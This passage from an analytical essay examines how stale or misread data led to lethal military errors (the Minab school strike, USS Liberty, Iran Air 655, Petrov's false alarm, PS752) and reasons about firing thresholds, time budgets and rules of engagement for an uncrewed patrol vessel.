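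One analyst had seen the change and wrote a remark about it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg story. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and nobody told commanders. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. The Decoder traces part of the problem to the age of the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes because its automated replacement is years late.

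The old record may have been flagged as out of date. CNN reported in July that the databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to hitting the school. Straight Arrow News, summarising CNN's report, says the warnings were in both the old database and its replacement. If this is right, the commanders could tell that their information was old, but the analyst's remark that would have shown them what had changed was somewhere else.

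US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that this left less time to finalise the target list. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before this attack, much of that work took several minutes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs and supports both targeting and command. Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the Minab site, which had been entered under its old label.

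According to the same officials, some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and denied that there was any evidence of a fault in its software. Both accounts can be true, because software can work as its contract requires while its users believe it does more. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that such beliefs are not uncommon.

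The accounts differ on how much AI mattered. In March, officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was a more likely cause. They also said that Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. By September, officials listed overreliance on AI among several causes. People had put the military label in the database years before. The September account concerns the later failure to notice that the label was wrong, and automation bias may have contributed to that failure.

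Another check, Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm, had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the Minab site, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were never mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly built functions into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The only source is one unnamed person, who said the functions had already caught some anomalies. It is impossible to judge how well they work without knowing how many anomalies they missed and how many false alarms they raised. They can also search only the data that Maven can reach, so they would have missed the 2019 remark unless someone had connected Maven to the tool that held it.

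The Pentagon has not published its findings, according to the available reporting. An officer from outside Centcom submitted the investigation in April, and Centcom has held it since. Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the standard further review of the intelligence, although one US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. In October, advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November the Russian outlet 72news.ru (2026), relaying a story in The Atlantic, still said the causes had not been stated. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and said in July that he did not think a conclusive report was possible.

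Even the number of dead is uncertain. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 in June, but its September account has more than 150, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156. Iranian state media reported 182, consisting of 168 children and 14 teachers, while Iranian officials told the New York Times that at least 175 had died. Reports also differ on the number of missiles, with two in Bloomberg's September account and three in Just Security.

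Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated data as a breach of the legal duty to verify targets. The Minab strike is strong evidence that outdated data can go uncorrected through repeated reviews, even when somebody in the same organisation has noticed the problem. It is not evidence that outdated data causes escalation. The strike came on the first day of a war the United States had already chosen to fight, and none of these accounts shows that Iran widened the war because of it.

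An older case comes closer, because the victim was not a party to the war. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. According to Barnes and colleagues, the CIA had relied on outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the target. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and the Chinese government broke off military talks but did not retaliate with force.

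### The USS *Liberty*

Late information can also be about a force's own ship. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in international waters off the Sinai coast, killing 34 of its crew and wounding 171.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had decided that the ship was too close to the fighting, and hours before the attack they sent orders for it to move away, eventually to 100 miles from the coast. None of the orders reached the *Liberty* in time, because communications staff sent some to the wrong stations and others waited behind more urgent traffic. Anyone in Washington who assumed that the ship had received its orders would have pictured it far from where it was. The fleet that believes its patrol vessel is in the assigned area is in a similar situation.

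The Israeli navy had its own problem with old information. By Israeli accounts, a reconnaissance aircraft saw the *Liberty* at about 6 a.m., and naval staff later marked it on their plot as neutral. At 11 a.m. an officer reportedly removed the marker because the position was out of date. Soon afterwards the army reported that a ship was shelling El Arish, a town on the coast. The navy sent torpedo boats, whose crews found a ship where the plot showed none. One crew also measured its speed at around 30 knots, which suggested a warship, although the *Liberty* was making about five and could not exceed 18.

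The officer was right that the position was out of date. At 18 knots, a ship can travel 90 miles in five hours, so the marker had become a poor guide to where the *Liberty* was. But the sighting also established that an American ship was in those waters, which was still true, and removing the marker discarded that information too. A circle with a 90-mile radius on the plot would have done little to help find the ship, but it would have given the officers a strong reason to check a target's identity again before firing.

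Whether the missing marker caused the attack is disputed. Israel apologised and paid compensation, and the official inquiries in both countries attributed the attack to mistaken identity. Many survivors never accepted this explanation, nor did senior American officials of the time such as Secretary of State Dean Rusk. The account of the marker comes from Israel, which had to explain the attack, so it is only a plausible example of a data failure.

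The attack on the *Liberty* does provide a little evidence about escalation. American carriers launched aircraft to defend the ship before their commanders knew who had attacked it. Israel soon admitted responsibility, and the fleet recalled the aircraft. President Johnson also used the hotline to Moscow to explain that American aircraft were on their way only to investigate. Late and missing information had brought two friendly countries close to a fight, and Israel's quick admission helped stop the escalation.

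### Expiry dates, forced re-checks and displayed age

Showing the age of each item is the easiest remedy. A display can print the minutes beside a symbol, fade the symbol as it gets older, or draw the growing circle around it. The circle is probably best for a moving object, because a tired officer doesn't have to multiply its speed by the age of the report. But people can see the age and carry on anyway. If CNN's sources are right, commanders did this before Minab. A warning is also less useful when many records carry it, because it no longer helps anyone choose between them. Nobody is aboard the patrol vessel to read a display, so its software has to take the age into account in its rules.

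An expiry date takes away that discretion by making an item invalid after a set time. For moving objects, the designer can calculate the time limit by dividing the largest acceptable radius by the object's top speed. If that radius is ten miles, a report of a fishing boat lasts an hour, a report of a 30-knot warship 20 minutes, and a report of a 480-knot aircraft 75 seconds. A single time limit for every track would be far too long for aircraft or needlessly short for boats. Buildings don't move, so the designer has to judge how often their uses change. Even a generous limit of three years would have caught the Minab record, as long as expiry blocked the strike.

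The *Liberty* shows how an expiry date can do harm. If a system deletes expired information, the screen looks clearer even though its operators should be less sure. The system should instead replace an expired position with a circle showing where the object could now be, and keep an expired identity as a dated note, such as "American ship, seen 6 a.m." Neither should count as grounds for using a weapon.

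A forced re-check goes further by blocking an item from the next step until someone has made a new observation. This looks like the best protection for fixed targets. At Minab, recent imagery would have shown what the building was used for, since commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed the painted walls and play markings. But analysts reviewed the building several times and the record stayed wrong. Reviewers therefore have to answer specific questions, such as what the building is used for today and which image shows it, and enter the answers in the database from which officers draw targets.

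In a planned campaign, there seems to be enough time for analysts to check a recent image of each target, although lack of time is the usual objection. If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. The intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military commands, according to Barnes and colleagues. Planners also do not have to check every target on the day of the attack. Ten minutes is only an assumption, however, and a difficult site could take much longer.

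When an unidentified aircraft is five minutes from a patrol vessel at sea, the re-check may consist of one camera image or one radio call. If the radio link is down and the camera shows only cloud, no new observation will come in time. The aircraft has to stay in the records as unknown, even if the last report on the airspace was marked as high confidence.

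## Judging identity and intent from partial evidence

Anyone dealing with the unknown aircraft has to judge both what it is and what its crew intends to do. Military displays often don't separate the two, because a label such as "hostile" can mean that an aircraft belongs to an enemy or that it is about to attack. Suppose a clear camera image shows the patrol vessel's operator that the aircraft is a jet patrol plane with the markings of the frigate's navy. The image would look the same whether the crew had come to take photographs or to launch a missile, so it identifies the aircraft without revealing the crew's intent.

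Sensors are good at identifying objects because identity has physical traces, such as the shape of a hull or the frequency of a radar. Engineers can also train a classifier, a program that sorts observations into categories, on thousands of correctly labeled images. Intent leaves few traces. It depends on orders that no sensor can see, it can change in mid-flight, and a capable attacker will behave like harmless traffic for as long as possible. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that Iraqi military aircraft in the Persian Gulf in the 1980s followed civilian air routes on their way to attack ships. It concludes that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight".

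Real attacks are also too rare to provide much training data for a classifier of intent. If a navy had good records of 20 attacks and its classifier recognised 19 of them, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. Exercises supply more examples, but the pilots behave as their own navy imagines an enemy would.

Knowing an aircraft's identity helps more to rule out hostile intent than to confirm it. An attack becomes very unlikely if the aircraft turns out to be an airliner, but only somewhat more likely if it turns out to be a fighter, because most fighter flights are patrols or training.

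### What one alarm is worth

A base rate is how often something happens in cases of a given kind, before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case. Suppose 1 in 200 approaches like this one is an attack, and the vessel has an indicator, such as a program that reacts to speed and heading, which goes off for 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless approaches.

Out of 20,000 approaches, 100 are attacks and 19,900 are harmless. The indicator goes off for 95 of the attacks and 995 of the harmless approaches. So only 95 of the 1,090 alarms, or about 9%, are real. An operator who hears that the indicator is "95% accurate" could easily believe that an aircraft that sets it off is almost certainly attacking.

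Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 19 (95% divided by 5%), as long as it is independent of the earlier ones. The odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to 19 to 199 after one alarm and 361 to 199 after two, a probability of about 64%. A third alarm raises the probability to about 97%.

It is hard to find indicators that are independent. If the second alarm draws on the same fleet report as the first, this is data incest again, and the probability of an attack stays at 9%. More commonly, the indicators overlap only partly. For example, both may depend on whether the aircraft has answered the radio. If the second alarm goes off for 95% of attacks but also for 60% of the harmless approaches that triggered the first, the probability rises only from 9% to 13%.

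The base rate may change too. During a war, perhaps 1 such approach in 10 is an attack, and a single alarm then raises the probability of an attack to 68%. Moving the base rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10 raises the odds slightly more than an alarm does, so a commander's belief that war has begun can affect the estimate as much as a sensor does. That belief may rest on an old or mistaken report. A commander can also easily count the same intelligence warning twice, first by raising the base rate because of it and then by treating it as evidence about this particular aircraft.

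### When the evidence justifies firing

How likely an attack has to be before a shot makes sense depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is attacking, *M* the cost of a mistaken attack on a harmless aircraft, and *A* the cost of a missed attack. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *M*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *A*. Firing is the better choice when the second is larger, which gives this threshold:

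*p* > *M* / (*M* + *A*)

In the calculation based on Schelling, the captain's penalty for starting a fight was the same whether or not an attack was coming. In this calculation, there is a penalty for shooting only if the aircraft was harmless.

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 10/11, or about 91%, if a mistaken attack is ten times as bad as a missed one. The higher figure seems closer to right for the patrol vessel, because it has no crew to lose and a mistaken attack might kill everyone aboard the aircraft.

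| Independent alarms | Probability of an attack | Both mistakes equally bad (threshold 50%) | Mistaken attack ten times as bad (threshold 91%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | Hold | Hold |
| One | 9% | Hold | Hold |
| Two | 64% | Fire | Hold |
| Three | 97% | Fire | Fire |

The table assumes an immediate decision, but taking another look first is often better. Suppose a captain considers the two mistakes equally bad and has had two alarms. If he fires at once, there is a 36% chance that the aircraft is harmless. If he first checks a third independent indicator, the probability that the aircraft is hostile will either rise to 97%, in which case he fires, or fall to 9%, in which case he holds fire. This reduces his overall chance of being wrong to 5%.

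Waiting does harm only if the aircraft is attacking and the delay lets it get through. In this example, he should take the third look unless the delay would give a real attacker about an even chance of success. At eight nautical miles a minute, the aircraft comes four miles closer during a 30-second radio call. If it carries missiles with a range of 13 miles, like the Mavericks that Iran had in 1988, it must fly another 27 miles before it can fire, which takes a little over three minutes. If its missiles have a longer range, it may already be close enough to fire.

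The formula needs only the ratio of how bad a missed attack would be to how bad a mistaken one would be, so nobody has to put a number on the lives of passengers, a warship or the start of a war. Every rule for firing already implies such a ratio. A captain who would fire once the chance of attack reached 10% is treating a missed attack as nine times as bad as a mistaken one, whether or not he has thought about it. A very rough ratio is often enough. After one alarm, holding fire is right unless a missed attack is more than ten times as bad as a mistaken one. After three, firing is right unless a mistaken attack is more than 34 times as bad as a missed one. A modest difference in the ratio changes the answer only after two alarms.

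The objection is much stronger when a mistaken shot might start a war. Nobody knows how likely that is, so the harm from a mistaken shot could be ten or ten thousand times the harm from wrongly holding fire. The vessel would need to be 91% sure that the aircraft is hostile in the first case and 99.99% sure in the second. A vessel with five minutes to decide is unlikely to get the five independent alarms needed to reach 99.99%. For an uncrewed vessel, this is a reason to forbid shots at aircraft altogether. Political leaders should choose the ratio of harms before the vessel sails, because arithmetic can't determine it.

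### The USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airport also served military aircraft. The flight was regular, but it left 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after takeoff, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

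The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and missiles. Aegis also recorded its data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare the tapes with what the crew said they had seen.

| | Aegis recording | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing all the way, to 13,500 feet | Descending near the end, to 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
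| Identification code | One in civilian use | One associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside its airway, about three miles from the centre | Turning off its route into an attack position |

The misidentification probably began with a badly aimed receiver. Aircraft answer a coded radio query with a code of their own. The sailor in charge of identification selected the Airbus as it took off, but his equipment did not follow the aircraft and stayed aimed near the airport for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day carried signals further than normal. He picked up a military code once, most likely from an aircraft on the ground, and announced an F-14. The code never returned, but the label stayed on the display, and the crew then addressed some of the ship's radio warnings to an "Iranian F-14". The Airbus pilot would have had no reason to think these were meant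 for him, and the investigators thought he was probably too busy with the climb to be listening to the distress frequency.

Investigators never fully explained the reports of a descent. One operator announced over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, and toward the end he was shouting. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed this on without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress rejects data that does not fit what they expect. The operator may instead have confused the aircraft's decreasing range with its altitude.

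The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* points to a mix-up in track numbers. The *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474. The ship's Aegis system then matched it with a track from the American frigate *Sides*, adopted that ship's number, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet. When Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which described the jet, not the airliner.

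Fogarty's investigators did not give this as the cause, but their timeline gives it some support. About two minutes before the launch, one operator briefly selected 4474, a number by then assigned to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 knots the crew reported and well above the airliner's speed.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but held off because his ship had detected no radar signals from it. He fired when it was about ten miles away. But the delay brought him few independent reports, because most of what reached him came from people who already believed the aircraft was an F-14. One officer did stand up and call out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, and Rogers acknowledged him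 by raising a hand.

The captain of the *Sides* saw a gradual climb and no signals typical of an F-14, and correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its better radar, had a clearer picture.

The Americans also had figures for estimating a base rate. In the month before the shoot-down, their ships had challenged 150 aircraft or vessels by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, so it was reasonable to guess that an aircraft worth challenging was military. But the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had come five months earlier, so apparently none of the 150 challenges had involved an attack. Zero in 150 is consistent with a true attack rate of up to about 2%. The rate on 3 July may well have been higher, since Iranian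 fighters had flown during a sea battle in April and intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend.

Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe said at a news conference that Rogers never got clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*).

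Crowe's defence of Rogers also describes a very low threshold for firing. The navy had a recent reason to set it low. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the frigate USS *Stark* with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and commanders then received clearer authority to fire first. If Crowe was right, more accurate reports to the captain might not have saved Flight 655 unless they had proved that it was harmless. Improving only the sensors would leave that threshold unchanged.

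The United States apologised and offered compensation, while Iran accused it of shooting the airliner down deliberately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Iran did not openly retaliate with force. It took its complaint to the UN's civil aviation agency and then to the International Court of Justice, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran United States Claims Tribunal*. The two governments settled in February 1996, and the United States expressed deep regret in the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. The payment for the incident was $61.8 million, part of a wider settlement of $131.8 million, according to records of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996).

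This terrible mistake did not lead to a wider war, but that is weak evidence that such mistakes are unlikely to start one. Iran was exhausted after eight years of fighting Iraq and was about to begin a ceasefire. A state in a stronger position that believed the shooting was deliberate might have responded differently.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile. Four more appeared to follow. His orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL, but he reported a false alarm. He relaxed only after about 23 minutes, when the missiles should already have landed, according to an article held by the National Security Archive. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds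 as launches.

Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm was the number of missiles. Briefings had taught him to expect a massive American attack, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, and his screens showed only five. He also described his judgment as a gut feeling, but this reasoning was sound. If 1 real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few, the small number favours a false alarm by 50 to 1. Even if the alarm itself favoured a real attack by 19 to 1, like the indicator on the patrol vessel, the combined evidence would favour a false alarm by more than 2 to 1, and Petrov would have had reason to think an attack less likely than before the siren went off.

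He had other reasons too. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* mentions that he distrusted the satellite system and that ground radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual. The radar was a separate check, but it could not have detected any missiles until minutes after launch, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first and became stronger as time passed.

The crew of the *Vincennes* also had strong expectations. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* describes their belief that an F-14 was leading a "coordinated attack" from the air and the sea. Petrov knew what a real attack should look like, so he could recognize that the warning he saw did not match. On the *Vincennes*, however, almost anything the aircraft did was compatible with an attack. An aircraft that sent out no radar signals could be an F-14 flying with its radar off, and one that used a civilian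 code or an airway could be an attacker in disguise. Both points were true, but together they left very little that an airliner could do to look innocent.

Petrov's expectation could have been wrong, however. An American planner who knew of it could have begun an attack with a handful of missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership. It is also unclear whether he prevented a war, as admirers often claim, because his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch. Much of what the public knows about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later.

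Arab News retold Petrov's story in September 2026 as a warning about AI in war. The same article quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the war with Iran, who promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That promise sounds reassuring after Petrov's case but less so after the *Vincennes*, where people also made the final decision and the crew got the altitude wrong even though the computer had it right.

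The two cases cannot show how often people or machines are right. Both are famous because of how they ended, and nobody has a comparable record of all the occasions on which operators accepted a correct warning, or ignored one and were lucky. Someone could argue for trusting people over machines, or the reverse, by citing only one of the two. Even a single air defence force can supply examples on both sides. Less than four weeks before Petrov's false alarm, the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Adding the loss of flight PS752 in 2020 or the Patriot missile incidents of 2003 would not make the sample more representative, because those cases are known for ending in disaster.

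Officers also use different technology now than in the 1980s. Aegis displayed tracks and Petrov's satellites raised an alarm, but neither system assessed what the other side intended. The two cases therefore give little guidance on how an officer would respond to a program that estimates a 97% chance of attack, especially if it does not show that all three of its alarms came from the same old report.

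## Setting what a unit may do when it cannot reach command

If the patrol vessel can neither identify the aircraft nor reach the fleet, what it does next depends on orders written before it sailed. Those orders can give it one of four broad levels of authority.

| Authority without contact | What the vessel may do about the unidentified aircraft | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Move away, broadcast a warning and record what happens | An attacker sinks or captures it |
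| Fire only in self-defence | Fire if the aircraft attacks or is clearly about to | The software misreads a harmless approach |
| Fire within stated limits | Fire if the aircraft meets a written list of conditions | The list does not fit the situation |
| Act on the commander's intent | Do whatever seems to serve the mission | Nobody can predict what it will do |

Rules of engagement usually mix these levels. A navy might let a ship fire at aircraft only in self-defence but let it sink armed boats inside a marked area. The rules also leave much to judgment. American rules, for example, allow force against "hostile intent", meaning the threat of an imminent attack, and rely on the commander at the scene to recognise it. A programmer has to replace that phrase with things a sensor can measure, such as speed, heading and radar signals. An airliner that flies toward a ship and does not answer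 the radio can meet several such conditions.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects that enforcing what an advanced AI system must not do will be far harder than directing it toward a task. Shanahan, a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, was writing about software agents near nuclear command. His point also supports giving a patrol vessel a short list of permitted targets, because a tester can check such a list more easily than a ban on anything provocative.

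### Hold, tight and free

Air-defence units operate under one of three weapons control statuses, which set their general permission to fire. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. A unit may therefore fire at an unknown aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

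Weapons free makes sense when commanders are sure that only enemies are in the area and a unit has only seconds to react. A vessel's 20-minute-old report cannot establish that no one else is there. Weapons tight is safer, but its safety depends on what the software counts as hostile. If the software puts every contact that does not answer in a category like Admiral Crowe's "unidentified assumed hostile" and treats that label as an identification, weapons tight allows nearly the same shots as weapons free. Weapons hold avoids this problem but still allows self-defence, which is hard to define for a machine.

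The statuses suit a poor link because each can be sent in a single word, but a status can go out of date. Suppose the fleet orders weapons free during an air raid and weapons tight when the raid ends. A vessel that receives only the first order will keep treating unknown aircraft as targets. The fleet can prevent this by giving every weapons-free order an end time, after which the vessel returns to weapons hold unless it hears otherwise.

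### Command by negation and mission command

Many naval commanders use command by negation, in which a captain reports what he intends to do and goes ahead unless his superior objects. This saves the time he would spend waiting for a reply. It works as long as his superior receives the report. If the link is down, the captain cannot tell from silence whether his superior agrees or never saw the report.

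A machine can reduce this danger by requesting a receipt. If headquarters confirms that it has the report and then sends nothing further, the vessel may proceed. If no receipt arrives, the vessel must hold. Some danger remains, because an automatic receipt shows only that a computer has the message, and an officer may not have read it.

Under mission command, the commander explains the purpose of an operation and gives subordinates more freedom to decide how to achieve it, even if that means departing from the plan. The Prussian army developed the idea in the nineteenth century, when a battle could change before a courier arrived with new orders. It works well for people when communications are poor, because a captain who knows what the fleet is trying to do can recognise when an order no longer makes sense. It also relies on years of shared training and on the captain having to answer for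 his choice.

A large language model can turn vague guidance into a plausible plan, but a commander has little basis for predicting how it will interpret that guidance in an untested situation. One compromise is to let software act on the commander's intent when moving and reporting, but not when using weapons. If the software misinterprets "avoid a fight" and moves the unit out of an area too early, the fleet can send the unit back.

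### The time budget for the approaching aircraft

The vessel needs authority of its own only if command cannot answer in time. The aircraft will arrive in 300 seconds. If a defensive missile needs 60 seconds to launch and reach the aircraft, the vessel needs a decision within 240 seconds.

| Step | Seconds, fast link | Seconds, slow link |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and track the aircraft | 40 | 40 |
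| Send a message to command | 45 | 90 |
| Command decides | 60 | 60 |
| Receive the reply | 45 | 90 |
| Check the situation again locally | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 220 | 310 |

The vessel has 20 seconds to spare with the fast link, but with the slow link it finishes its last check 10 seconds after the aircraft arrives. Running the local check while waiting for the reply would save 30 seconds, but 280 seconds would still be too long.

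The steps other than messages take 130 seconds, which leaves 110 for both messages, or 55 each. A link can meet this limit on average and still often miss the deadline. Suppose 80% of messages take 45 seconds and the rest take 90, for an average of 54. One slow message is enough to miss the deadline, so both have to be fast. If the delays are independent, that happens only 64% of the time.

The time budget also depends on the aircraft being dangerous only once it arrives. If it carries the missiles considered earlier, which have a 13-mile range, the time available to decide falls to about 140 seconds, and even the fast link is too slow.

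With wider authority, the vessel can act without either message or the decision at headquarters. Detection and the local check take 70 seconds, leaving 170. But the vessel avoids a late decision by deciding without the only people who might know that the aircraft is a patrol plane. That may be a reasonable choice for a vessel defending a crowded ship, but it is a poor one for a vessel protecting only itself.

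Withdrawing after the aircraft appears gains very little time. If the vessel runs directly away at 30 knots, the aircraft needs 320 seconds to catch it instead of 300. Withdrawing earlier, such as when the link first slows down, may prevent the encounter, because the frigate's captain would have no reason to call for an aircraft. But it does not by itself lengthen the warning, because the vessel's radar will detect the next aircraft at about the same distance wherever the vessel is. Withdrawing early also lets an opponent clear the area by jamming the link.

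Positioning the vessel better can give command time to decide. With the slow link, the vessel needs 370 seconds of warning, including the 60 for the missile, so someone has to detect the aircraft about 49 miles away instead of 40. The vessel could stay where another ship's radar extends its view, or where a relay speeds up messages. This limits how much sea it can patrol, but it seems the best of the three remedies for a vessel that is allowed to fire at aircraft. If the owner forbids such shots, the vessel can start moving away as soon as it detects the aircraft, without waiting for an answer from command.

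### Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack and had positioned mobile missile launchers around Tehran. About four hours later, one of these launchers shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian officials denied responsibility for three days. According to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), Iran eventually admitted that it had mistaken the plane for an American missile.

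The first detailed official account is *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), by Iran's Civil Aviation Organization. The crew moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north, so the apparent direction of every target was off by 107 degrees. The airliner was coming from the airport to the south-east, but the operator's screen showed it approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

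The operator reported the target to a coordination centre 25 seconds after detecting it, but the message did not get through. He waited 20 seconds and fired, then fired again 30 seconds later. Under the Iranian procedures, an operator who could not reach the centre and had no order to fire was "not authorized to fire". In effect, he was under orders to hold but acted as if he were under command by negation, free to fire unless told not to.

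About 20 minutes before the first shot, the Iranian military's air-defence coordinators had approved the flight's departure, according to the same investigation. That information could have stopped him, but it is not clear whether anyone passed it on to the launcher.

The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) examines Iran's final report using open sources and classified intelligence. The Canadian team accepted that the operator had probably misidentified the plane and found nothing to contradict the claim that he fired without approval, but it disputed much of the rest of the report.

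| Question | Iranian account | Canadian assessment |
|---|---|---|
| How did the launcher become misaligned? | The crew moved it 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. | So short a move does not normally require realignment |
| Was it operating before the flight? | It was on standby until five minutes before take-off | It was probably operating, given the high alert |
| Did the operator try to report the target? | Yes, but the centre has no record of the message | Nobody could confirm that he tried |
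| Why did the link fail? | Jamming or overload, according to an Iranian general | If it failed, overload is more likely; there is no evidence of jamming |
| Who was to blame? | The operator made a series of errors | His commanders also failed, as did the leaders who left the airspace open |

The dispute over whether the launcher was on standby matters because nine other flights had left the airport that morning. If the launcher was operating, its crew would have seen some of them in the wrong place too, and officers who compared the crew's reports with their own radar picture should have noticed the discrepancy. The Canadian team concluded that the officers very likely missed several chances to notice it, but the team inferred this largely from normal military procedure and had no access to the launcher or its crew. Iran's investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their inquiry,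 so neither account settles the matter.

The two governments do agree that the operator needed approval and fired without it. A written rule depends on the person at the controls to follow it. The designers of an uncrewed vessel can also build the weapon so that it cannot launch without a coded signal from command. That lock would have prevented this shot, unless someone at headquarters had made the same mistake.

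A lock would not have corrected the radar's alignment. Software permitted to fire at anything approaching from Iraq could have followed its limits exactly and still hit the airliner. A useful safeguard is to check the radar picture, before any permission takes effect, against an object whose position is known. Flight 752 was broadcasting its position normally, so comparing that broadcast with the aircraft's radar track would have exposed an error of more than 100 degrees.

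The case is limited evidence about escalation because Iran shot down an airliner leaving its own capital, and most of the victims had ties to Iran or Canada. Shooting down a crewed American aircraft would have put much more pressure on Washington to retaliate.

### Positive control and predelegation in the Cold War

Militaries had to decide what units should do without orders long before they had uncrewed vessels. In the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers, adopted a procedure it first called "fail safe" and later "positive control". On a warning of attack, bombers could take off and fly toward the Soviet Union, but they had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. A bomber whose radio failed would therefore return home. This let commanders respond to a doubtful warning without committing themselves to war.

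However, observers on the ground could not tell whether a bomber was going to turn back. In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained about the flights to the UN Security Council. Positive control also had a military weakness, because an enemy who destroyed Washington quickly enough could prevent anyone from sending the order to proceed.

Predelegation was meant to close that gap. In late 1959, President Eisenhower approved instructions that let top commanders use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Burr (2001) published the instructions. Eisenhower had first delegated this authority in the mid-1950s for the air defence of American territory, and he later extended it to other kinds of attack.

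A 1957 draft reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* allowed commanders to use only the size and number of weapons necessary, and only against necessary military targets. It also required them to report any use to the president immediately. The National Security Archive found that Eisenhower worried commanders would pass their authority further down, and wanted to require specific presidential approval before they did.

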